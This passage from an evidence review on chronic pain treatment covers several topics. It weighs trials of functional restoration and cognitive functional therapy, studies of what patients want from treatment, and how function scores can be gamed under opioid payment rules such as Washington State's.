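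Fordyce's first reply applies to fewer people than the slogan does. It only works for patients who say the pain deprives them of nothing they want. Ruth is back at work with her pain still at 7, but she may very much want to be rid of it. The reply also depends on the pain being hard to relieve, which a clinician can only know after trying.

Fordyce, Brockway and colleagues (1986) later ran a randomised trial, reported in *Acute back pain*, with people whose back pain had started in the previous ten days. They found no difference between behavioural and traditional care at six weeks. After 9 to 12 months, the traditional group looked more "sick" on scores that combined work status, use of health care, pain drawings and how impaired patients said they were. But the groups did not differ on either measure of activity. The gains were in how patients described themselves and used services, roughly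 as a sceptic would predict. The trial was also weak. PEDro, a database that rates physiotherapy trials, gives it 4 out of 10, partly because nobody was blinded and too many patients dropped out of the follow-up.

### Functional restoration for injured workers

In the 1980s Tom Mayer, an orthopaedic surgeon, and Robert Gatchel, a psychologist, set up a programme in Dallas called functional restoration for workers with disabling back injuries. They drew on sports medicine, whereas Fordyce had used learning theory. Staff measured how much patients could lift and how long they could keep going, then raised the training load according to those measurements, not the patients' pain. Patients also had counselling and practised tasks from their jobs, because the goal was to get them back to work.

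In 1987 Mayer, Gatchel and their co-workers reported that 87% of treated patients were working two years later, compared with 41% of a comparison group. Patients were not assigned at random, and Bendix, Bendix and colleagues (1996), in *Multidisciplinary intensive treatment for chronic low back pain*, point out that the comparison groups in the American studies were patients whose insurers would not pay for the programme. An insurer that refuses to pay for rehabilitation may also dispute the injury itself, and a worker who is fighting over a claim has reasons to stay off work that are unrelated to back pain. Some of the 46-point gap was therefore probably not due to the treatment.

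Bendix and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the programme in Copenhagen. They wanted to know whether it would still work in Denmark, where a low-paid worker could get more from a disability pension than from a job. They assigned 55 of 106 people with at least six months of disabling back pain to three weeks of full-time treatment and left the other 51 to find care elsewhere.

Among patients who came back for a check four months later, 64% of the treated group and 29% of the control group were able to work, which included studying and looking for a job. In the same groups, 17 of 45 treated patients and 10 of 49 control patients had full-time jobs. Median back pain was 5.7 out of 10 in the treated group and 6.9 in the control group, although the team had not tried to reduce pain, which it thought unrealistic. Disability scores were 12.1 and 16.8 out of 30, respectively.

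These percentages leave out ten patients assigned to treatment who never started, dropped out or couldn't be reached, and two controls. If all the missing patients were unable to work, the rates would be 53% and 27%, still nearly double. But after two years the two groups were level, and two further trials by the Copenhagen team, both using exercise classes as the comparison, had different results.

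| Programme compared with | Checked after | Able to work: programme | Able to work: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care found elsewhere | 4 months | 64% | 29% |
| Care found elsewhere (same trial) | 2 years | 52% | 51% |
| Exercise twice a week for 6 weeks | 2 years | 80% | 55% |
| Exercise three times a week for 8 weeks | 1 year | 75% | 69% |

The last comparison covers only patients who finished treatment. In that trial, 36 hours of hard training did nearly as well as the programme, which took 117 hours over three weeks.

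In a Finnish trial, 293 patients had either three weeks of intensive training with group therapy for managing their disability or ordinary Finnish inpatient rehabilitation, which had fewer hours of exercise and a lot of passive treatment such as massage. A year later, 26% of the intensive group and 23% of the ordinary rehabilitation group had taken more than 30 days of sick leave. Bendix and colleagues attribute this result to the Finnish team's goal, since the team set out only to improve physical capacity and employed no specialists in getting people back to work. If they are right, function is too broad a target, because a patient can get stronger without getting any closer to a job.

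### What the programmes contain

One clinician can provide multimodal care, but an interdisciplinary programme needs a coordinated team with shared goals. Researchers use these terms, and "multidisciplinary", almost interchangeably, so a trial's label doesn't reliably indicate what care its patients received.

The Copenhagen programme, for example, was full-time. Patients started at eight with an hour of aerobics and an hour of weights, then spent ninety minutes practising work tasks such as lifting, gardening or sitting at a desk. After lunch they had relaxation, a psychological group, stretching and a class on a topic such as anatomy, medication or sex, and they finished with games or a swim. They also learned to write a job application. Two or three new patients joined each Monday as others finished, so people in their third week could encourage those in the first week, which is the hardest.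 Most patients had more muscle pain at the start, and the staff kept them training through it.

The programme at the University Hospital in Osijek, Croatia, is a present-day example. *Impact of the Osijek Multidisciplinary Biopsychosocial Program on Chronic Low Back Pain* (Hnatešen, Radoš and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of 7 to 12 patients who attend every working day for four weeks, from 8:00 to 14:30. They have education and group exercise in the morning, then individual sessions, acupuncture and physical therapy in the afternoon. The team includes a pain doctor, a rehabilitation doctor, a psychiatrist, a psychologist, a physiotherapist, an occupational therapist, a nutritionist and a nurse. The psychological treatment draws on cognitive behavioural therapy and on acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people do what matters to them while they are still in pain.

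### Effects on pain and disability

The largest body of evidence is the Cochrane review of multidisciplinary rehabilitation for chronic low back pain, which Kamper and colleagues updated in 2014. They pooled 41 trials with 6,858 participants, many of whom had already tried other treatments without success. In the long term, compared with usual care, the programmes lowered pain by about 0.5 points on a 0 to 10 scale and disability by about 1.5 points on the 24-point Roland questionnaire.

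Most estimates of the smallest important change on the Roland are between 2 and 5 points, and the usual threshold for pain is 1 point. The average programme falls short on both measures. Some patients will have gained more than the average, as in the opioid trials, but the average gain is modest for about a hundred hours of treatment.

A year after treatment, patients from the programmes had nearly twice the odds of being at work as patients who had only physical treatments, such as exercise or physiotherapy, but there was no clear difference compared with usual care. This is odd, because one would expect usual care to be less effective than physical treatments. The two results come from different sets of trials, in countries with different sick pay, so the programmes may have done better in some places than in others.

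The 2001 review *Multidisciplinary rehabilitation for chronic low back pain* concluded that only intensive programmes improve pain and function. It found that less intensive outpatient programmes did no better than ordinary outpatient therapy or usual care. A later trial casts doubt on the conclusion that programmes must be intensive to work.

RESTORE, an Australian trial of 492 people with disabling chronic back pain, tested cognitive functional therapy, in which one physiotherapist does much of what a team does elsewhere. The physiotherapist explains how pain works and supervises the patient in trying feared movements, such as bending to pick something up. The patient then builds up ordinary activities and gets coaching on habits such as sleep and exercise. One group had this therapy, another had it with sensors that gave feedback on their movement, and a third had usual care. *Multidisciplinary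 expert consensus on clinical diagnosis and therapies for low back pain*, a 2026 guideline, reports that at 13 weeks both therapy groups scored 4.6 points better than usual care on the Roland disability questionnaire. The benefit held at a year, and the sensors didn't add to it. The guideline strongly recommends the therapy for selected patients.

In *Cognitive functional therapy with or without movement sensor biofeedback versus usual care*, Hancock, Smith and colleagues (2025) followed up with the trial's patients after three years, because the effects of back pain treatments usually fade within months. The main results, as given by Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, compare with the Cochrane figures as follows.

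| Advantage over usual care | Pain (0 to 10) | Disability (Roland, 0 to 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane review, long term | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| RESTORE after 3 years, therapy alone | 1.0 (95% CI 0.5 to 1.6) | 3.5 (2.0 to 4.9) |
| RESTORE after 3 years, therapy with sensors | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) | 4.1 (2.6 to 5.6) |

These effects are large for back pain, where effects of any size rarely last three years. The pain result matters for Ballantyne and Sullivan's dispute with their critics because therapy focused on movement and activity still lowered pain by a point or more. A patient starting it therefore has some reason to hope for less pain as well as a fuller life.

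There are reasons to think the true effect is smaller. PEDro reports that 359 of the 492 patients agreed to take part in the later follow-up and 312 completed it, 63% of those who started. People who felt the therapy had helped may have been more likely to return. Usual care also often involved very little care. Physiotutors (2023), a teaching site for physiotherapists, reports that only 38% of the usual care group saw a health professional about their back, and those who did had a median of three consultations, against seven in the therapy groups. Patients also knew which group they were in, and they rated their own function on the Roland.

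Physiotutors also writes that the therapy groups "largely exceeded" the smallest important change, because their Roland scores nearly halved. But that drop includes any improvement the patients would have made anyway. The fair comparison is with usual care. After three years, the difference was 3.5 to 4.1 points, which is above the lower estimates of the smallest important change and below the highest.

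The advantage is less clear when the therapy is compared with stronger treatments. *Comparing the effectiveness of group-based exercise to other non-pharmacological interventions*, a 2020 review, reported moderate evidence of no difference between the therapy and group exercise after six and twelve months. It also found limited evidence, from one study, that patients who had the therapy coped better and felt more confident about managing their pain.

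The Osijek trial did compare its programme with an active treatment. Hnatešen and colleagues randomly assigned 128 patients, who had been in pain for a median of seven years, to the programme or to what they called multimodal care, which meant acupuncture and daily sessions of mild electrical stimulation, ultrasound and magnetic therapy. Both groups stayed on their usual medicines. Having all four treatments in one day would take 43 minutes, compared with about six hours in the programme.

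Patients in both groups reported less pain and disability at the end. According to the abstract, the programme group did significantly better on pain, disability, quality of life, stress, anxiety and sleep quality. The results section supports less than that. When the team compared the changes in each group, the programme group had improved more in energy, depression and anxiety, and had cut back more on sleeping medicine. The gain in physical functioning was borderline significant (p = 0.05). The results section does not report a clear advantage in pain intensity, which was the trial's main outcome even though the team described the programme's goal as restoring function. Daily step counts from smartwatches also did not differ between the groups.

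Even the gains in mood are uncertain. Although patients were assigned at random, the programme group started with worse disability, more anxiety, poorer sleep and more other illnesses. People who start in a bad state have more room to improve and often drift back towards their usual state whatever treatment they get, but the researchers compared raw changes without adjusting for this. They also took the final measurements on day 28, the last day of treatment, when patients had just spent a month with an attentive team and had not yet had to manage at home. The trial gives little reason to prefer the programme to much less treatment, though it can't rule out later benefits.

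### Testing the aim itself

All these trials compare packages of care. Patients in the Osijek programme had different goals from the comparison group, but they also had more hours of treatment, more exercise, more company and a psychologist. To test the effect of the goal alone, researchers would have to give two groups the same staff, hours and available treatments, and have the staff adjust treatment according to function in one group and the pain score in the other.

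A Swiss trial comes closest to answering this question. Kool, Oesch and colleagues first reported it in *Increasing days at work using function-centered rehabilitation* (2005), and the one-year results are in *Function-centered rehabilitation increases work days* (2007). PEDro rates the trial 8 out of 10. It included 174 inpatients with back pain, mostly men, who had been on sick leave for at least six weeks. One group had three weeks of care that emphasised activity despite pain, with work simulation and strength and endurance training. The other had three weeks of care that emphasised pain reduction, through mobilisation (a therapist or the patient moving the joints), stretching, some strength training and a short course on back care.

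Over the following year, the function group worked an average of 118 days and the pain group 74. The median was 39.5 days in the function group and 0 in the pain group, so at least half of the pain group did not work at all that year. The function group had about twice the odds of returning to work (odds ratio 2.1, 95% CI 1.1 to 3.9). The groups did not differ clearly in unemployment or in how many patients received compensation for permanent disability.

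This is the best evidence that aiming at function gets more people back to work, but the groups differed in more than their aim. The function group had four hours of treatment a day and the pain group two and a half. Their exercises also differed, and one group practised the tasks they would face at work. The extra ninety minutes a day could explain some or all of the result.

A trial comparing the two aims may not be able to hold everything else constant. A physiotherapist who wants a man back at the warehouse will have him lifting boxes, while one who wants his pain down may start with massage. Much of an aim's effect comes from changing which treatments people choose, and a trial that fixed the treatments in advance would remove that effect. Drugs would allow a cleaner test, because two groups could have access to the same medicines, with doctors adjusting the dose to the pain score in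 one group and to agreed activities in the other. The SPACE trial of opioids came close to this but used the PEG and functional goals to adjust treatment in both groups.

Other trials show that aiming at function can fail. Graded activity, a direct descendant of Fordyce's quotas, did well in a trial of airline workers reviewed in Wilke's *Tough Love for Low Back Pain*. Workers who had it were off work for another 58 days, compared with 87 under usual care. Pain and function improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them. But in *Multidisciplinary rehabilitation for subacute low back pain*, a randomised trial in people whose pain had lasted weeks rather than months, graded activity slowed the return to work. Workers who had it returned at 0.4 times the rate of the others, and their functional status was worse. Changes at the workplace worked better, and patients who had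 them were back after a median of 77 days instead of 104.

The two trials differed in their patients, employers and timing, so nobody can say which difference mattered. But they show that exercising to a quota does not reliably improve function, even though that is its purpose.

Reviewers at the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment found adequate evidence in a later trial that workplace changes plus graded activity can return people with chronic back pain to work, even when their pain hardly falls. In Norway, by contrast, *The effect of work-focused rehabilitation* (2014) compared two forms of multidisciplinary care, one standard and one focused on the patient's job. The work focus made no visible difference to the median time to return to work, which was 161 days with it and 158 days with standard care.

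Similarly, a 2010 pooled analysis of exercise trials found that exercise cut the odds of being unable to work in the long term by about a third. It found no clear sign that using Fordyce's behavioural methods or tying the exercises to the job made a difference, but with only 17 comparisons against usual care, it could easily have missed a modest effect. The evidence seems stronger for getting people to move than for any particular way of setting the goal.

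### Cost and access

A full-time programme uses a lot of staff for few patients. If Osijek runs one four-week group of up to 12 people at a time, it can treat at most 156 patients a year. Copenhagen took two or three new patients a week, which comes to about the same. Bendix and colleagues accept that such programmes are expensive but argue that they can save money on pensions, sick leave and visits to doctors.

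The difficulty is that a hospital or insurer pays for the psychologist, while the savings often go to the employer or pension fund when the patient goes back to work. This problem affected the American patients whose insurers refused to pay for functional restoration and who then served as its comparison group. In Osijek, basic health insurance covers the full cost, and patients generally wait no more than a month.

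Cognitive functional therapy is far easier to provide, since it needs one physiotherapist and about seven visits. The RESTORE team estimated that, including lost work, it cost society AU$5,276 less per patient than usual care over the first year, or AU$8,211 less with the sensors. The first figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval AU$24 to AU$10,529). The therapy's weak point is training. In Rheum Live (2025), Hancock and colleagues call for many more clinicians to learn it and for trials in other health systems, and note that clinicians vary a great deal in how they deliver it. A trial with specially trained physiotherapists may show better results than patients would get at an ordinary clinic.

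Guidelines are beginning to bring these programmes to ordinary doctors' attention. Scotland's guideline network, SIGN, published *Management of chronic pain* for non-specialist settings in November 2026. It covers pain management programmes and occupation-based treatments as well as drugs, but leaves out treatments that only hospitals and specialist centres can deliver.

Many patients would not get into a programme even if one were nearby. The Osijek trial excluded people with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, extreme fatigue, poor concentration, low motivation, too little literacy for the questionnaires and classes, or disability too severe for them to manage the programme. Another 34 of the 162 people the team assessed declined because taking part seemed too much of a burden. Colin, who is drowsy and in bed for much of the day, would probably have met several of the exclusion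 criteria, though he needs help with function more than most.

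## Is better function what patients want?

Most people with chronic pain want both to hurt less and to do more. When researchers ask them to rate outcomes separately, they rate nearly all of them as important. In one study that asked patients to rank their goals, nearly half ranked less pain first, while their doctors most often ranked better function first. Those patients were on long-term opioids and expected to discuss their pain treatment that day, so other patients may be less likely to rank pain first. Still, treatment that aims only at function leaves out something many patients sought care for.

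### Rating outcomes one at a time

Turk, Dworkin and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying important outcome domains for chronic pain clinical trials*, asked patients how they would judge a treatment. The project was part of IMMPACT, the initiative that produced the usual bands for changes in pain scores. The team first held four focus groups, with 31 people in total, at clinics in Texas, Florida, New Jersey and Maryland. The groups named 19 parts of life that pain had affected and that they would want a treatment to improve. The team then asked about all 19 in a survey on the website of the American Chronic Pain Association, a charity that helps people manage their pain, and analysed answers from 959 people.

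Respondents rated each of the 19 items from 0 (not at all important) to 10 (extremely important). All were rated as important, and most respondents gave scores of 8 or more. Besides less pain, they cared most about enjoyment of life, emotional well-being, fatigue, weakness and sleep. Turk and colleagues concluded that functioning and well-being are proper targets for treatment.

The survey supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show what patients would give up to get these things. Respondents could rate all 19 items 10, so they didn't have to choose between them. The question also asked how important each item was in terms of pain's impact on the person's life, so someone could rate sleep 9 because pain ruins their sleep, even if they don't think treatment should put sleep first. Several of the highest-rated items describe how life feels more than what a person can do. Turk and colleagues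 did not include paid work, the main outcome in many rehabilitation trials, among the items they singled out.

Smaller studies have had similar results. In *Improving patient-provider communication about chronic pain*, 16 patients came up with 37 treatment goals and rated them. They gave an average of 9.79 out of 10 to "To be able to do more with less pain", which combines better function and pain relief. *Preferences for Chronic Pain Treatment Among Indigenous Peoples* describes focus groups in the Pacific Northwest, where most participants chose both pain intensity and pain interference as outcomes of main interest. The third most common choice was relying less on painkillers. Participants wanted ways to manage pain that would reduce their need for medication, but stressed that they didn't want a cut in medication to count as success in itself.

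When clinicians can choose as many goals as they like, their answers are similar to patients'. In *Perception gaps between healthcare professionals and people with CLBP*, a British survey on chronic low back pain, 94% of 32 GPs called functional improvement important and 81% called pain reduction important. Among 53 physiotherapists, 85% called functional improvement important and 91% called pain reduction important.

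### Ranking goals after a visit

In *Goals of Chronic Pain Management*, Henry, Bell and colleagues (2017) asked patients and doctors to rank their goals. They studied 87 visits to doctors in specialist training at two clinics in Sacramento, California, between late 2014 and early 2016. The patients had taken opioids every day for at least 90 days for muscle or joint pain, rated their average pain at 4 or more, and expected to talk at the visit about controlling it better or changing their medicine.

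Right after the visit, the patient and the doctor separately ranked five goals: reducing pain intensity, reducing the pain's effect on daily activities, reducing its effect on enjoyment of life, minimising harmful side effects of pain medicines, and finding the cause of the pain. Patients ranked the goals by what mattered most to them, and doctors by what they would prioritise for that patient.

Reducing pain was the top goal for 48% of patients, and finding its cause was the top goal for 22%. Doctors put daily activities first for 41% of the patients and side effects first for 26%. The list counted daily activities and enjoyment as separate goals, but a single goal combining them would still have come well behind pain, because those two and side effects together were the first choice of only about 30% of patients.

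Henry and colleagues counted a patient and doctor as agreeing if the patient's first goal was among the doctor's top two, which happened in 38% of visits. If doctors had ranked the five goals at random, it would have happened in 40%. Patients and doctors differed most over pain intensity, which the doctor ranked higher than the patient did in only 14% of visits.

Surprisingly, patients who disagreed with their doctors were no less happy with the visit, and the doctors found those visits no more difficult. One possible reason is that 86% of patients were seeing their usual doctor, whom they may have trusted enough to accept a plan they didn't fully agree with. Another is that patients and doctors never discussed goals openly, so they didn't notice the disagreement. Patients' ratings were also so high (a median of 24 out of 25 for trust) that a difference would have been hard to detect.

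The ranking doesn't show whether patients wanted less pain for its own sake or as a means to something else. One woman may put less pain first because she wants to stop hurting, and another because she thinks she can't garden until the pain eases. Henry and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that patients may not separate how strong their pain is from how much it interferes with their lives. If many patients were like the gardener, their disagreement with their doctors was partly about what has to improve first.

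Other studies have found more agreement between patients and doctors, with both favoring relief. In a pain clinic study reported in Fierce Healthcare's *At pain clinic, treatment expectations of patients and physicians focus on relief*, 74% of patients and 70% of physicians said that pain relief would be a satisfactory outcome. Patients said they would be most disappointed by no improvement in pain, and physicians by causing harm. In *Investigating Functional Impairment in Chronic Low Back Pain*, an interview study, patients and specialists rarely treated function as a primary goal. The researchers found this worrying and blamed a lack of correct information about what pain does to people. They may be right, but if researchers treat a preference for relief as a misunderstanding, no answer from patients could count against functional goals.

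### Which patients would take risks for relief?

The risks people will accept for a treatment may be better evidence of what they want than what they say is important. In *Measuring Pain Impact Versus Pain Severity Using a Numeric Rating Scale*, Fraenkel, Falzer and colleagues (2011) interviewed 249 outpatients with chronic muscle or joint pain and asked each to choose between a highly effective treatment with high risks and a mildly effective one with none. *Improving Pain Assessment in Clinical Practice*, a conference report of the same study, gives the number who chose the riskier treatment as 183 (73.5%).

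The team then looked for what distinguished those 183 from the rest. Neither the 0 to 10 intensity score (p = 0.16) nor physical functioning (p = 0.11) predicted the choice, but a measure the team called pain impact did (p = 0.04). It came from 18 questions about how patients saw their pain. Several of these questions tended to get similar answers, so they seemed to reflect one underlying perception.

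This suggests that how badly someone wants relief depends on how much the pain burdens them, which a clinician can't tell from a pain score or a list of what they can do. But the evidence is thin. The p-values are too close together to show that pain impact predicts better than the other two, and only 43% of eligible patients took part. The choice was also hypothetical. Highly effective drugs for chronic pain are rare, and opioid trials show that patients who accept high risks would often get only a mild benefit.

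Asking patients whether their pain is tolerable can also change how many seem to need stronger treatment. In a study by Markman and colleagues, described in Healio's *‘Is your pain tolerable?’ Asking may result in less risky pain management* (2020), only 52.6% of the 137 patients with pain scores of 7 to 10 called their pain intolerable. Among the 211 patients with scores of 4 to 6, 19% did. Markman and colleagues think that a doctor who hears that moderate pain is tolerable may be less inclined to start a risky treatment. That seems sensible, as long as the doctor remembers that people also learn to tolerate pain they would very much like to be rid of.

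Researchers could measure how much pain relief patients would trade for function by offering them a series of choices between treatments that differ in both. Campbell, Settumba and colleagues used this method, called a discrete choice experiment, with people who had chronic pain not caused by cancer. Their treatments differed in side effects, risk of addiction, pain interference, activity goals and several other features, but not in pain intensity, so the results don't show how much relief patients would give up for better function.

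### The treatments patients call helpful

In August 2026 Naimi Shirazi and colleagues published a review of intake forms from 226 adults at a pain clinic in Indiana. According to Feldy's *What 226 chronic pain patients rated as their most helpful treatments*, an article on a site about movement, the patients came to Indiana University Health between January 2023 and March 2024. Their average age was 45, and about four in five were women. They rated 56 treatments and found massage, oxycodone (an opioid), psychotherapy, physical therapy and exercise in water the most helpful. The most widely tried treatments were not the highest rated.

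Supporters of either approach could cite this list, because it includes a strong painkiller as well as treatments that aim to get people moving and coping. But patients decided for themselves what "helpful" meant, which may have been a good evening after a massage, or going out again after psychotherapy although the pain was the same. The ratings also don't show how well the treatments work in general. Patients who have oxycodone or psychotherapy are not a random sample, and all the patients who gave ratings still had enough pain to need a specialist clinic. People tend to remember the relief that follows a dose better than a slow loss of benefit over the following year.

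### Relief for its own sake

People want an anaesthetic when a dentist drills a tooth, even though they could chew just as well the next day without it. They want it because being in pain is bad, whether or not it stops them doing anything, and the same is true of pain that has lasted six years. If a safe treatment lowered a patient's pain from 7 to 4 and changed nothing else in her life, a clinician who judged it only by function would have to call it a failure, but the patient would not.

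Ballantyne and Sullivan didn't deny this. They objected to chasing a low pain score with opioids, which is a reason to refuse a patient a higher dose. The harm opioids do is a much weaker reason to stop asking whether a treatment has eased the pain, since exercise and psychological therapy can also ease pain.

Some patients have worked out their own compromise. In the blog post *A Perspective On Pain Scales* (Harihareswara, 2022), Sigrid Ellis, who has chronic pain, describes a 0 to 10 scale based on medication and daily tasks. At 3, her usual medicines let her do her normal tasks and nothing more. At 7, she has to skip some tasks or hand them to other people, and at 10, nothing helps and she can do none of them. She doesn't aim for 0 because the medicine needed to reach it would soon endanger her life. She wants to stay between 2 and 4, reach 1 on special days, and have emergency drugs that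 bring "relief if not functionality" on rare bad days.

Ellis's scale mostly measures function, and she devised it because doctors who saw her joking when her pain was a 7 thought she was exaggerating. But her plan for the worst days aims only for relief. A clinic that adopted her scale and then refused her the emergency drugs because she spent those days in bed would have misunderstood her.

### When "focus on function" sounds like a refusal

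A patient asks for something to ease her back pain, and her doctor replies that they should focus on function. The doctor may mean that this is the surest way to a better life, but the patient may think the doctor doesn't believe her or has given up. If the doctor is also lowering her opioid dose, or her insurer pays only while her function improves, she has good reason to take it that way. According to *Prioritizing patient values for chronic pain care* (Sullivan, Vowles and colleagues, 2023), patients may ask, "Don't you believe I have pain? Don't you believe that I deserve relief?"

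The U.S. Pain Foundation's *A Chronic Pain Crisis* (2022) reports that about 63% of the people it surveyed felt stigmatised by the professionals treating them. A charity's survey may attract people with bad experiences, and the figure doesn't show how many had heard the word "function" from a doctor. Still, in the small study of 37 treatment goals, the only goal all the patients endorsed was having providers who understand their pain and limitations.

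Henry and colleagues suggest that guidelines that put function first may also reinforce some doctors' habit of avoiding talk about symptoms they don't think they can reduce. These doctors could avoid an awkward conversation while still following the guideline. Henry and colleagues recommend communication training, mainly to help doctors show patients the value of functional goals and safe prescribing. Training could also help doctors find out when a patient's first priority is less pain.

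In October 2026 NHS England published *What matters to patients*, a guide by its improvement programme Getting It Right First Time (GIRFT) to talking with patients about chronic pain. The GIRFT team asked people who live with chronic pain, and clinicians who know it well, what staff most need to understand about the condition and explain to patients. Their answers became a list of seven points, including that scans can be normal when pain is present, that chronic pain can be managed and can improve, and that decisions are made with patients. The list does not rank pain relief against function.

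Of the guide's seven example patients, only James, who lost a leg in an accident, is described as wanting to get back to activities, and he is afraid that they will make his pain worse. Maria, who has back pain and a normal scan, wants to know why nobody is suggesting injections. Daniel, who finds it hard to work with rheumatoid arthritis, has heard that pain can improve and asks whether his could. Priya, who is 15 and missing school, feels that people dismiss her pain as exaggerated.

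The results of cognitive functional therapy show that pain can improve. Saying so lets a clinician recommend activity without seeming to give up on relief. A doctor who tells Maria to expect a fuller life but no change in her pain is more pessimistic than the evidence warrants.

### Disability, old age and dying

The U.S. Pain Foundation's report also gives an estimate that pain costs the United States at least $560 billion to $635 billion a year in medical care and lost productivity. Campaigners have good reason to quote such figures to governments, but judging an individual's treatment by productivity leaves out many patients. Only 13% of the people in the Sacramento study had a job, while 52% were unable to work and 34% had retired. Days at work, the deciding measure in the Swiss trial of function-centred rehabilitation, would not measure a retired patient's progress.

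Broader measures of function can also be unfair. An 86-year-old woman may be able to do a little less each year even if her pain improves. If a treatment lets her get through the night without crying, her function score may still fall by the next review. Someone with nerve pain after a spinal injury may have adapted so well to using a wheelchair that pain relief would make their activities less miserable without adding new ones. In both cases, the clinician has to ask about the pain itself to learn that the treatment worked.

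Supporters of functional goals can fairly reply that function was never supposed to mean only work. Sullivan and colleagues give examples such as walking a pet around the block or seeing friends regularly, which suit many retired and disabled people. This answers the objection about productivity, but it doesn't help someone who already does everything she wants to while in pain, or someone whose body won't let her do more.

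Ballantyne and Sullivan keep the pain score as the guide to treating people who are dying. Henry and colleagues excluded anyone receiving palliative care or active cancer treatment, so their rankings don't show what such patients want. It is harder to choose a goal for people who are declining but not yet close to death. A man with advanced heart failure and an arthritic hip may live another month or another three years. The case for putting his comfort first gets stronger as his time gets shorter, but the shift from care aimed at function to care aimed at comfort is gradual. His doctor would do better to ask him what he wants the remaining time for, and to ask again when he gets worse.

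### Starting from the patient's values

Ballantyne's co-author Sullivan and his colleagues propose asking everyone with chronic pain a question like that. They think primary care is stuck in a "pain reduction regime", in which doctors and patients believe that life can improve only after the pain falls. They cite research in which pain more often fell after function, mood and sleep improved than before. If that holds generally, the woman who is waiting for less pain before she gardens has the order wrong and may wait a long time.

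Patient Priorities Care is a method that Tinetti and colleagues developed for older people with several illnesses. A nurse or social worker first helps the patient say what matters most in life, and together they turn this into specific, realistic activity goals. The patient then says which kinds of care are helpful or burdensome and what trade-offs are acceptable, and takes the results to the doctor. This usually takes less than an hour.

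In the team's pilot, six people with chronic pain and an average age of 78 completed the steps in about 30 minutes each, and all said they enjoyed answering the questions. This shows that older patients can complete the steps, but not that the steps help them. The team also ran a 99-person controlled pilot of a related online programme with telephone coaching. Compared with specialist pain care alone, the programme gave patients more confidence in managing their pain and more satisfaction with treatment. Among the 82 people who completed the study, those in the programme also improved more in activity, pain interference and pain intensity, but leaving out people who dropped out can make a programme look better than it is.

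A much larger trial has since tested the US Department of Veterans Affairs' Whole Health approach, which builds care around personal health goals. Researchers randomly assigned 764 veterans with chronic pain to Whole Health, seven group sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) or usual care, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *VA’s holistic approach for chronic pain beats CBT, study finds* (2026). *The Veteran Affairs' Whole Health Approach for Chronic Pain Management* (2026) reports that Whole Health did better than CBT on long-term pain interference. But the Whole Health group also had coaching, an app, mindfulness and acupuncture, so the result can't be attributed to starting from their goals.

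Sullivan and colleagues have a good answer for patients who want less pain so that they can do something else. Once a coach knows that a man wants to walk his dog, the two of them can work on the walk directly, and pain relief may follow. Patients can still talk about their pain. In earlier research on Patient Priorities Care, they mentioned it more often than any other obstacle to their goals.

The method helps less when a patient wants pain relief for its own sake. Suppose Ruth is back at work and sleeping, but her pain is still at 7. When a coach asks what matters most to her now, she says she wants her back to hurt less. The coach can ask what she would do if it did, and she may answer that she already does all of it, in pain. In Patient Priorities Care, the coach asks for an activity at this point, and Sullivan and colleagues see it as a strength that the method plays down symptom goals.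 They don't say what a clinician should do if the patient thinks it over and still cares most about relieving the symptom.

A clinician who takes the patient's values seriously would have to accept Ruth's answer. She may also value staying alert at work and avoiding dependence on a drug, so accepting it doesn't mean prescribing whatever lowers her pain score fastest. She and the clinician could try cognitive functional therapy or a non-opioid medicine for a fixed period, and agree beforehand to stop if her pain hasn't eased. The 0 to 10 score is the right measure for that goal, as long as her work and sleep don't get worse.

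## Can function scores be gamed when payment or treatment depends on them?

Function scores can be gamed. The clearest evidence comes from American rehabilitation, where staff rate how well patients move and look after themselves, and their employer's income depends partly on the ratings. These ratings have tended towards the scores that bring in more money. People with chronic pain usually rate their own function. There is less evidence on how much they slant their answers, but they can often easily tell which answer would help them. Function is not obviously harder to misreport than pain, though it is easier to check.

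### Who gains from which score

Whether people are tempted to raise or lower a function score depends on what it is used for. The table includes two examples from Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people over 65.

| Situation | Who gives the score | Who gains | Answer that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient must show benefit to keep a drug | Patient, through the doctor | Patient | Poor function before the drug, better function on it |
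| Someone applies for a disability benefit | Applicant | Applicant | Poor function |
| Medicare pays a rehabilitation hospital more for disabled patients and judges it on their improvement | Hospital staff | Hospital | Poor function on arrival, good function on leaving |
| Medicare compares hospitals by how patients do after a new hip or knee | Patient | Hospital | Poor function before surgery, good function a year later |

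After a joint replacement, patients have nothing to gain from their function scores. The hospital does, but it can't simply record better ones. In the other three situations, the person who gives the score gains from it or works for an organisation that does.

Function scores can be gamed without false answers. A doctor can take the first measurement in a bad week, use whichever questionnaire shows the larger change, or avoid patients who are unlikely to improve. A worker who is off sick and taking opioids often faces two of these situations at once.

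### Washington State's 30% rule

Washington State's workers' compensation system pays for the treatment of people injured at work. Its opioid rules in the Washington Administrative Code, *Definitions associated with opioid authorization and payment* (2013), count an improvement in function as clinically meaningful if it is at least 30%, compared with either the patient's baseline or the score before a change of dose.

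Washington's Department of Labor and Industries, or a self-insured employer, applies this test at several points. After the first six weeks, the Washington Administrative Code's *Opioid authorization requirement for the subacute phase (6-12 weeks)* requires the doctor to verify a meaningful improvement in both function and pain. After twelve weeks, the code's *Opioid authorization requirement for the chronic phase* (2013) no longer requires an improvement in pain. The doctor must show that function improved earlier on the drug and submit a time-limited plan for how the drug will help the worker return to work or get through retraining.

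From then on, the doctor has to review the treatment at least every 90 days. The Washington Administrative Code's *Opioid authorization requirement for ongoing chronic opioid therapy* (2013) allows payment to continue at a stable dose if the worker has kept the improvement or scores 4 or below for pain interference. If the doctor raises the dose, the worker must then show a meaningful improvement.

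These rules date from 2013. The Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *WSR 25-11-071* (2025) amended 36 sections of the department's regulations, largely to let psychologists and physician assistants take charge of some claims, but it did not change the opioid sections.

Doctors apply for payment on the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Chronic Opioid Request Form*. They circle a number from 0 to 10 to rate how much pain has interfered with the worker's daily activities over the past month. Each number has a short description. At 10, the worker stays in bed all day and feels hopeless about life. At 8, the worker gets up but doesn't get dressed and stays at home.

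A worker whose score starts at 8 needs it to fall by 2.4 points, to 5.6 or lower. The doctor can only circle whole numbers, so the score has to reach 5.

| Score at the start | Highest score that passes | Description of that score on the form, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | Gets dressed, has minimal activities at home |
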